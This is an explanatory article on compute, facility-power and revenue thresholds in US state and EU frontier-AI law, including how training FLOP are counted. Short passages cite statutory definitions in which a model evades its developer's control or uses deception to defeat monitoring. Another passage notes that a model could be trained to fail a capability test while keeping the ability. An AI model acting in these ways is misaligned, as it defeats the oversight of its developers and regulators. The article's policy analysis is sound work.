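# Facility power, training compute or revenue as triggers for AI obligations

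## What a regulatory trigger is and how to judge one

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence generally cover only a small group of developers, which they usually identify by a number: the computation used to train a model, the power or capacity of a data centre, or a company's revenue, spending or users. This measurable condition is the law's trigger, or threshold, and a legal duty applies once a model or company meets it.

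A company might rent several thousand chips in a data centre it does not own, train a model there over three months, and then sell access to the model through an app. A legislature that wanted to regulate this company could measure the electricity the building draws, the computation used in the training run, the company's revenue last year, or the app's monthly users. The choice affects who carries the duty, because the building belongs to a landlord who may have other tenants and know little about the model. It also affects when the duty can begin, because the building exists before training starts, while the app has no users until after release.

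Legislators worry about a model's capability to do serious harm. Facility power, training compute and revenue don't measure that capability directly, but they are easier to measure, so they serve as proxies. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice, described a threshold in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) as a simple decision rule in which regulators compare a quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whoever is above it. American law has many such rules. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. The exact figure is always somewhat arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on an earlier version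 of the California report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, give the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66.

### Why laws use a proxy

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give several reasons why a law cannot easily start instead by testing every model for dangerous capabilities and regulating the ones that have them. Scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can rise because the questions leaked into the training data, and they can shift with small changes in wording. A test for help with biological weapons needs rare expertise and involves sensitive information. Even when testers find no sign of an ability, they can hardly ever show that the model lacks it, since users may later draw it out with new tools or prompts. There is no standard method, so two honest evaluators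 can reach different conclusions about the same model. Thorough testing is also slow and expensive, which is hardest on small organisations and academics.

Governments test some models before release. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluation agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Testing five developers is manageable, but testing everyone who trains a model would not be, so somebody has to decide which developers to test before testing begins.

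Timing is the harder obstacle, because developers can test only a model that exists, and some duties have to start earlier. A model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may be worth stealing before training ends, so security has to be in place during training. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also applies before a model is finished. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins to train a large enough model, and it must publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model.

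### Who comes under the law, and what they must do

A trigger determines which companies a law covers. Legislatures choose separately what those companies must do, and those with the same trigger have chosen differently. Illinois borrowed its computing and revenue thresholds from California and New York, but it also requires covered companies to hire independent auditors, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as a first for a US state AI law. A single law can also impose different duties on different groups. In California, any frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only a "large" developer, with over $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments. Separating the trigger from the duties matters because, as Arnold and Bernardo observe,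 disputes over burden often focus on the threshold when lighter duties or an exemption would solve the problem better.

It also matters whether crossing the line settles which safeguards a developer needs or only prompts a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine the safeguards. They would allow a few precautions from the outset, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They conclude that, in general, cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and less definitive duties. They find the same approach in the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, which begin with the concentration of a contaminant and go deeper only if it passes a set level.

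SB 53 comes close to this. A large frontier developer that passes the legal threshold must define its own thresholds for dangerous capability and describe the safeguards that follow from its assessments. Passing the legal threshold subjects the company to these duties without establishing whether its model is dangerous.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that legislators write them as powers of ten. The threshold in the three state laws, 10^26, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need about 400 million years to reach that number.

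FLOP/s, with the stroke and the "s", means operations per second. It is the speed of a chip or of a cluster of chips. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to how fast it is going. Heim and Koessler work through the case of a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so a week at full speed gives

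3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

By the same arithmetic, 10,000 of these chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would take a little over five weeks. Real chips run below their peak, so the true times are longer. The second cluster is ten times as fast, but both training runs use the same total number of operations. A law that counts total operations therefore covers both runs or neither, while a law that counts operations per second can cover one cluster and not the other. The two measures are easy to confuse. CSIS spells out FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second" in a passage on training thresholds, which are totals.

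A megawatt is a million watts, and it too is a rate. Five hundred two-kilowatt kettles boiling at once draw one megawatt. A data centre's rating is the most power it can draw at any moment, and does not measure how long the chips run or what they compute.

Gross revenue is all the money a business takes in before subtracting costs, so a company can have a large gross revenue and still lose money. SB 53 adds together the annual gross revenues of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controller. The statute does not define "annual gross revenues".

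### Catastrophic risk in US state law

Whether a trigger finds the dangerous models depends on what counts as danger. The definition in SB 53, in AGORA's copy, concerns a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. (A frontier model is a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general-purpose one, that took more than 10^26 operations to train.) The disaster must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses and damage of over $1 billion. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

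- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

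The New York State Assembly (2026) print of the amendment to that state's RAISE Act uses the same wording. New York's governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, "virtually identical". New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. European law is broader and, according to CSIS, covers infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm. A trigger that suits the American definition could therefore miss much of what European legislators meant to cover.

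The American definition of catastrophic risk is partly circular. It covers only risks from frontier models, and training compute determines which models are frontier models. A model just below the compute threshold therefore cannot pose a catastrophic risk under the statute, however dangerous it is. To find out what the trigger misses, one has to ignore that condition and ask which models, of any size, could contribute to the same harm.

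### Five tests

Heim and Koessler list six features of a good metric, the California working group highlights three considerations, and Arnold and Bernardo add four more. Many of these overlap, and most fit under five tests: tracking of dangerous capability, timing, ease of measurement, resistance to avoidance, and burden on firms that legislators did not mean to cover. Some are already in legislation. When California's Department of Technology makes its yearly recommendations on the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify it.

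Most importantly, a trigger should track risk, so that models above the threshold are generally more capable of catastrophic harm than models below it. A filter can tolerate a loose connection to risk, but a measure with no connection is useless, even if it is easy to take and available early. More training compute is linked to better predictions, better predictions to greater abilities, and greater abilities to greater risk, though Heim and Koessler concede that each link is imperfect.

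One test of a trigger is whether anyone knows the number before the danger exists. A developer can estimate training compute while budgeting, but it can measure capabilities only once it has a model and count users only after release. Learning the number late limits the duties a law can impose. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, a developer that learns only after release that the law covers it is unlikely to have followed special rules for its training data.

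A trigger is easy to measure if different people get the same answer at little cost and someone other than the developer can check it. Pistillo and colleagues note that cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, and an auditor could use those records to work out the total compute used in training. Outsiders may be unable to see the size of a training data set. If companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not, a problem the working group identifies in an earlier AI policy in New York.

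Avoidance means getting below the threshold without making the model less dangerous. Training compute is fairly hard to avoid in this way, because a developer that uses less of it, with the same methods, generally ends up with a weaker model. A benchmark score is much easier to avoid, since a developer could train a model to fail the test and keep the ability. A developer might still avoid a compute threshold by building several models that each stay under it and combining their outputs. Arnold and Bernardo single out distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains much of the larger model's ability.

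The California legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Company size is a poor way to identify those companies. The working group warns that a general size test could cover a very large company from another industry that is only trying out AI, and could miss a small developer with a highly capable model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The burden can also grow without any change in the law, because as computing gets cheaper, more developers, including smaller ones, can afford to exceed a fixed compute threshold.

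These tests conflict because direct measures of capability track danger better than compute does, but they are available later, cost more and are easier to dispute.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A trigger can be over-inclusive, covering models that pose little danger, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. Suppose 20 developers each have one model, and five of the models are dangerous. The table compares three possible triggers. All the numbers are invented.

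| Trigger | Models covered | Dangerous models caught | Covered without need | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low line | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Higher line, same proxy | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Better proxy | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the threshold exempts three harmless models but also misses one additional dangerous model. With the same proxy, a legislature can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A better proxy misses no more dangerous models than the lower threshold does and burdens no more harmless ones than the higher threshold does.

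How much each error matters depends on the duty. If the duty is a report that costs $50,000, the lower line imposes $150,000 more in unnecessary costs than the higher line, a modest price for catching another dangerous model. If the duty is an audit that costs $5 million, the difference is $15 million. A legislature might still accept that cost to help prevent a billion-dollar disaster, but paying for one audit might put a small developer out of business. This is why Heim and Koessler would set a higher line for stricter duties.

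In practice, nobody can fill in the table with confidence, because finding out which models are dangerous would require the tests that the proxy replaces. The entries also change over time. Arnold and Bernardo expect any fixed threshold to become outdated, perhaps both because large models above it turn out to be manageable and because better methods produce dangerous ones below it. California's legislators anticipated the second problem, writing in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

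## Training-compute thresholds in US and EU law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023, made 10^26 operations a threshold in US federal policy. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, but California, New York and Illinois have since written the same figure into statutes. The European Union's AI Act uses a tenth of that figure, 10^25, and treats exceeding it as evidence about a model, though the developer may dispute that evidence.

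### Order 14110 and its two thresholds

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", rather than imposing that duty on developers directly. These are broadly trained models that could also serve dangerous ends. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The Secretary also had to define which models were large enough to count, and keep that definition up to date. Until the Secretary defined them, the interim thresholds were more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for training any model, and more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

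Biological sequence data are strings of letters representing DNA, RNA or proteins. A model trained on them could help someone design a dangerous organism or toxin even if its training used far less computation than a leading chatbot's, so the order set this threshold a thousand times lower. A thousand of the A100 chips described earlier, running at full speed, would reach 10^23 operations in under four days but would need about ten years to reach 10^26.

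Companies above either threshold were to report on three matters:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology published testing guidance, the reports had to include the results of any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The reports went to the federal government and covered planned training, so officials could learn of a model before it existed.

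The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test for such models combined the same 10^26 threshold with a minimum size for the computing cluster.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, removing both thresholds from federal policy. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda that he revoked together. Three states later adopted the higher threshold, but none adopted the one for biological models.

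### From the order to three state laws

The law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110. California's earlier threshold, in SB 53, also mirrors it. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. It also covered models distilled from such a model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment, negotiated with lawmakers, that replaced this definition with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute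 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The amendment removed both the spending test and the distillation clause, so a small model trained on a frontier model's outputs now counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. Commentary from 2025 can mislead on this point.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with almost the same wording. In early December 2026 only California's law is in force.

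### The definition, clause by clause

Under all three statutes, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point.

A **foundation model** must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model trained only on weather records would fail the first condition however much computation its training used, and a model trained only on DNA probably would too. A DNA model trained with 10^24 operations would have been at ten times the biological threshold in Order 14110, but it would be at one-hundredth of the state threshold and might not be a foundation model. This gap is odd because expert-level help with biological and other weapons comes first in the states' own list of catastrophic risks.

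The statutes count "integer or floating-point operations" toward their thresholds. Executive Order 14110 defined an integer operation as one that involves only whole numbers. Floating-point operations can handle fractions, and most training uses them. Because the statutes count both, a developer can't avoid the threshold by doing more of its arithmetic in whole numbers. The EU presumption refers only to floating-point operations.

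**Later training.** The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. If a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. A developer can therefore release a model below the threshold and later exceed it by training the same model further.

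In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with 10^26 operations, so no model meets the definition on the first day of a run. Because the law also counts intended use, a company that starts a run with a budget of 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the start, while one that budgets 8 × 10^25 is not unless it later decides to extend the run past the threshold.

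The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits California's reference to intent. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using computing power that meets the specification. A company could argue that it does not meet the specification until the run passes 10^26. A court might reject that reading because it would make the word "initiates" almost redundant, but California's wording avoids the argument.

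New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only license, host or deploy other developers' models, or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law also exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

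### What compute alone requires

Most of the demanding duties in these laws fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that also meet a $500 million revenue test. A developer that meets only the compute threshold has three main duties.

The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Besides the basic facts already described, the report must state what kinds of output the model produces, any general restrictions on its use, and how the public can contact the developer. The developer can include this information in a longer document, such as the model card that companies often publish with a release. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redaction and keeps the unredacted version for five years. The report does not have to discuss risk. A California State Assembly analysis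 calls the report required of these developers a "high-level transparency report".

The transparency report requirement applies only when a developer deploys a model. The statutes define deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research. A smaller frontier developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use therefore owes no transparency report on it.

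Frontier developers' second duty is not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The third is to report critical safety incidents to the state. The statutes list four:

- unauthorised access to, or alteration or removal of, a model's weights, if it results in death or injury;
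- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under the first item, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not by itself a critical safety incident if nobody has yet come to harm.

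| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts to believe that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

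In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In Illinois, the safety frameworks and audits required of large developers are delayed until January 1, 2028, but the three duties above apply as soon as the law takes effect.

In New York, a developer that crosses only the compute threshold takes on duties that the state has little means of enforcing with fines. The New York State Senate's print of the amendment allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from a large frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the statute, but the penalty section provides no fine for doing so. A print of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*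 from before final passage has the same limit.

### The EU's two figures

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models in two tiers, each with its own compute figure. The lower figure, 10^23 operations, helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a model trained with more compute than that will usually count as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The figure is indicative, and a narrow model above it, such as one that only transcribes speech, can still fall outside the definition. The biological threshold in Order 14110 is the same number but is unrelated. Developers of general-purpose models have duties such as keeping technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing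 a summary of their training data.

The higher figure, 10^25, is in the Act itself and concerns "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an annotated copy of the provision, a model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators are to assess with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The EU therefore uses computation as evidence of the capability that defines its category, whereas the American states define theirs by computation directly.

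The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that came into force in July 2026, did not change the higher figure. The Commission's copy of the Act, which follows the consolidated text as at July 27, 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus added or altered, and none are in Article 51. The lower figure is in guidelines outside the Act, so amending the Act would not change it.

Since August 2, 2025, developers of these models have had to notify the European Commission and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. By then, most of the relevant developers had signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply.

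### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model has high-impact capabilities or the developer knows that it will. Because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have these capabilities, passing that threshold is enough to trigger the deadline. Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, gives the reason for such early notice. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it says that developers plan their computing well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The three state laws require no such notice from a developer that passes only the compute threshold, so it can begin a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in California without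 telling the state.

With its notification, the developer may argue that the model should not be in the category, but it has to meet a demanding standard to substantiate the argument. *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52*, a guide from the compliance vendor The Art of Service, paraphrases the test as whether the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the category.

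The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, describes this power as a complement to the threshold and calls for an overall assessment of the model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used in training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. If the amount of computation is unclear, the Commission may use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training as an indication of the model's size.

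The Commission's power to designate individual models is useful for distilled models. If a company trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations on the outputs of a much larger one, and the smaller model performed nearly as well, the presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still designate it. New York's original law would have covered some such models automatically. None of the three state laws now lets an official add an individual model.

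### A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations

The two approaches differ most clearly for a model whose training compute falls between the thresholds. For example, if a Californian company trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sold it in Europe, New York and Illinois, the training compute would be five times the EU threshold but half the American one.

In Europe, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25, which could be while it is still budgeting for the run. Unless it persuades the Commission otherwise, it must then assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks. Under the three state laws, it has no obligations for this model, whatever its revenue. It would not have to publish a transparency report, or even report an incident in which the model escaped its control and people died. California and Illinois encourage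 but do not require developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold. Other laws, such as negligence law, would still apply.

The company could reasonably argue to the Commission that its model's capabilities are not high-impact, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. The same abilities can therefore be high-impact in one year and ordinary a few years later. A developer whose model is far behind the leading systems could submit test results to show this. The state definition does not allow this comparison, but the company does not need it for this model.

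Adding 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and change the American result, because the modified model would then be a frontier model in all three states. The company would have no way to contest that status, even if the extra training had not made the model more dangerous.

### What a rebuttable presumption adds

A legal presumption lets a decision-maker treat one fact as established once somebody has shown another. A rebuttable presumption holds until someone proves it wrong. Here, the Commission can presume high-impact capability from the amount of training compute, which is easy to show and which the developer already knows. A developer that disagrees has to produce the evidence.

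Because the presumption can be rebutted, the Commission can exempt a harmless model above 10^25 FLOP without changing the threshold for other models. Under a fixed definition, exempting that model would require changing the law, which would also exempt dangerous models trained with the same amount of compute. Rebuttal helps only with models that the threshold covers unnecessarily. For dangerous models that the threshold misses, the EU relies on the Commission's separate power to designate them.

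The presumption also brings back some of the difficulties that led legislators to use a proxy. To decide a dispute, the Commission has to judge what a model can do. Testers can seldom prove that a model lacks an ability, so the developer, which bears the burden of proof, may often lose. California's fixed definition avoids these disputes because a company can work out its status from its training budget. A European developer just below the 10^25 threshold, by contrast, must also consider whether its model has high-impact capabilities, because if it does, the developer still has to notify the Commission.

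If a developer owed only the states' basic transparency report, a right to contest the classification would hardly be worth officials' time. The EU requires continuing risk assessment and mitigation above its 10^25 threshold, so developers there have more reason to want to escape the classification. The EU can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Missing such a model is the more serious error, and the three state laws provide no way to correct it for an individual model.

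## How training compute is counted

To compare a training run with a legal threshold, a developer has to express the run as a number of operations. Developers have no direct record of this total, so they estimate it from either the size of the model and its training data or the hardware and how long it ran. In 2024 Heim and Koessler observed that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both approaches and list what belongs in the total. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The American state laws also count operations but give no method for doing so.

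### Counting from the model

For a large language model, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, explains where the 6 comes from. The model first makes a prediction about each token, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, bringing the total to six.

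A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only a few of its many sections. The idle parameters add no arithmetic, so the formula includes only the active ones. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 400 billion of them for each token counts as a 400-billion-parameter model.

If that model trains on 40 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

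A training run of 9.6 × 10^25 operations is nearly ten times the EU threshold of 10^25 but 4% below the American threshold of 10^26. Reinforcement learning using a tenth as much compute would add 9.6 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.056 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds.

The formula leaves out some of the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the texts. The omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They recommend a more detailed formula for models trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

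### Counting from the hardware

The second method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. In language-model training it is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The run of 9.6 × 10^25 in the earlier example would end about 28 hours earlier. Assuming 42% utilisation instead of 40% would raise the developer's hardware estimate for that same run to just above 10^26.

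The hardware method counts all the computation the chips did, including training that does not fit the first formula's assumption of 6 operations per parameter per training token. It therefore cannot separate activities that share the same chips, and it misses work done on another company's machines. The model-based method can separate the stages of training, but it requires parameter counts and data sizes, which developers often treat as trade secrets.

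### How accurate the estimate must be, and when it is due

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work in which the gap reached a factor of two. The European Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For a reported 9.6 × 10^24, the true total could be between 6.7 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25, so the model might already be over the EU threshold. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

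A developer whose two estimates fall on either side of the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower one. Erben and colleagues proposed requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 would give 1.01 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The Commission did not adopt this rule.

Under the guidelines, a developer should first estimate its training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate passes 10^25, the two-week notification period begins. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the developer calculated it. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, even after release, because the Commission treats later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle.

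This timetable looks workable for a conventional run. Erben and colleagues think a developer has only a rough idea of total training compute three to twelve months ahead, when it is planning the infrastructure, but a high-confidence estimate in the last days or weeks before training, when it commits the chips. The timetable suits a continuously updated model less well, because there may be no single moment when the developer commits the chips.

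The state laws have no comparable schedule or error margin, but a developer in California or New York still needs to estimate its training compute in advance because the compute it intends to use counts.

### What goes into the total

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and they should always count computation that directly updates its parameters. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts later training along with the original run, as the California and Illinois laws do, but none of the three definitions goes into more detail. New York's act includes a section on rulemaking authority, which might let officials settle some of the points below.

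#### Reinforcement learning

All these laws count reinforcement learning, which uses compute in two steps. First, the model writes answers, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The developer then trains the model on some of those answers, which takes six. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 9 trillion tokens of answers and the developer trains it on the best 1 trillion. Writing takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations and training takes 2.4 × 10^24, for a total of 9.6 × 10^24, which is the extra tenth assumed above.

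| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Original run only | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Original run and training on the chosen answers | 9.84 × 10^25 | No |
| All of that, and writing the answers | 1.056 × 10^26 | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines support the last row because they count the generation of private training data, including any that the developer discards. Erben and colleagues also include it, because the answers depend on the model's state at that moment. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it only 10^11, so counting the training alone would leave out more than 99% of the operations. New York's act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both generating the data and training on it, but a developer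 close to the threshold could argue otherwise.

Whether to count training done after the original run matters more than it did a few years ago. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the original run, partly because later training usually added around 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. A year later, Erben and colleagues put later training at roughly 20% of the computing budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Some techniques still use very little compute. In one stage of preference training, the 405-billion-parameter model Tülu learned from pairs of better and worse answers. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or one eighty-thousandth of the model's original training.

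#### Failed runs

Developers run many experiments before and during the development of a large model. The European Commission excludes experiments that improve the final model only through what people learn from them, as well as failed attempts at making synthetic data if the developer discards the results. Erben and colleagues also exclude abandoned branches of training, comparing them to published research that benefits everyone. The state laws contain no rule on this, but their use of the singular in "the original training run" suggests that a discarded run does not count. Someone who calculates the total from a cluster's entire running time would include that run by mistake.

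#### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are training examples that a model produced. Under the EU rule, a developer must count the operations used to generate them unless the data are publicly accessible. A company that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must therefore count the operations used to generate all 100. The rule exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because they may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

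Erben and colleagues would have excluded reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledged that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They argued that a data set can be stored and used to train many models, and that an auditor can seldom tell which model generated it. They also wanted companies that make their own data to be treated the same as companies that buy it. The guidelines make no exception for purchased data, so a buyer may need figures that only the seller has. A developer could also lower its count by publishing a data set it would otherwise have kept private. The state laws are unclear on whether generating data before the original run counts as part of that run.

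The EU total excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. It also excludes the compute used to train the larger model in distillation.

#### Merged models

When a developer combines the parameters of several trained models into one model, the European Commission adds up the computation that went into those parameters. Combining ten models trained separately with 10^25 operations each would give a count of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would also add the counts when a developer averages models trained on different data, counting any shared starting model only once. But they would use only the largest component's count, 10^25 here, when a developer assembles existing models into a mixture-of-experts. They concede that a company could exploit this by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

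Separate models that work together raise a different problem. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned described a system of six openly available models that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark, and found it unclear how compute thresholds would apply to it. Erben and colleagues would not add up the models' training compute, because combining their answers changes no parameters. The state definitions concern a single foundation model and include no rule for either case.

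#### Number formats

Chips can store numbers at different levels of precision, using more or fewer bits. Each time a developer halves the number of bits, from 32 to 16 or from 16 to 8, the same chip can typically perform about twice as many operations per second. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the cluster of 100,000 chips ran at twice the speed with the same utilisation, it would reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks instead of four.

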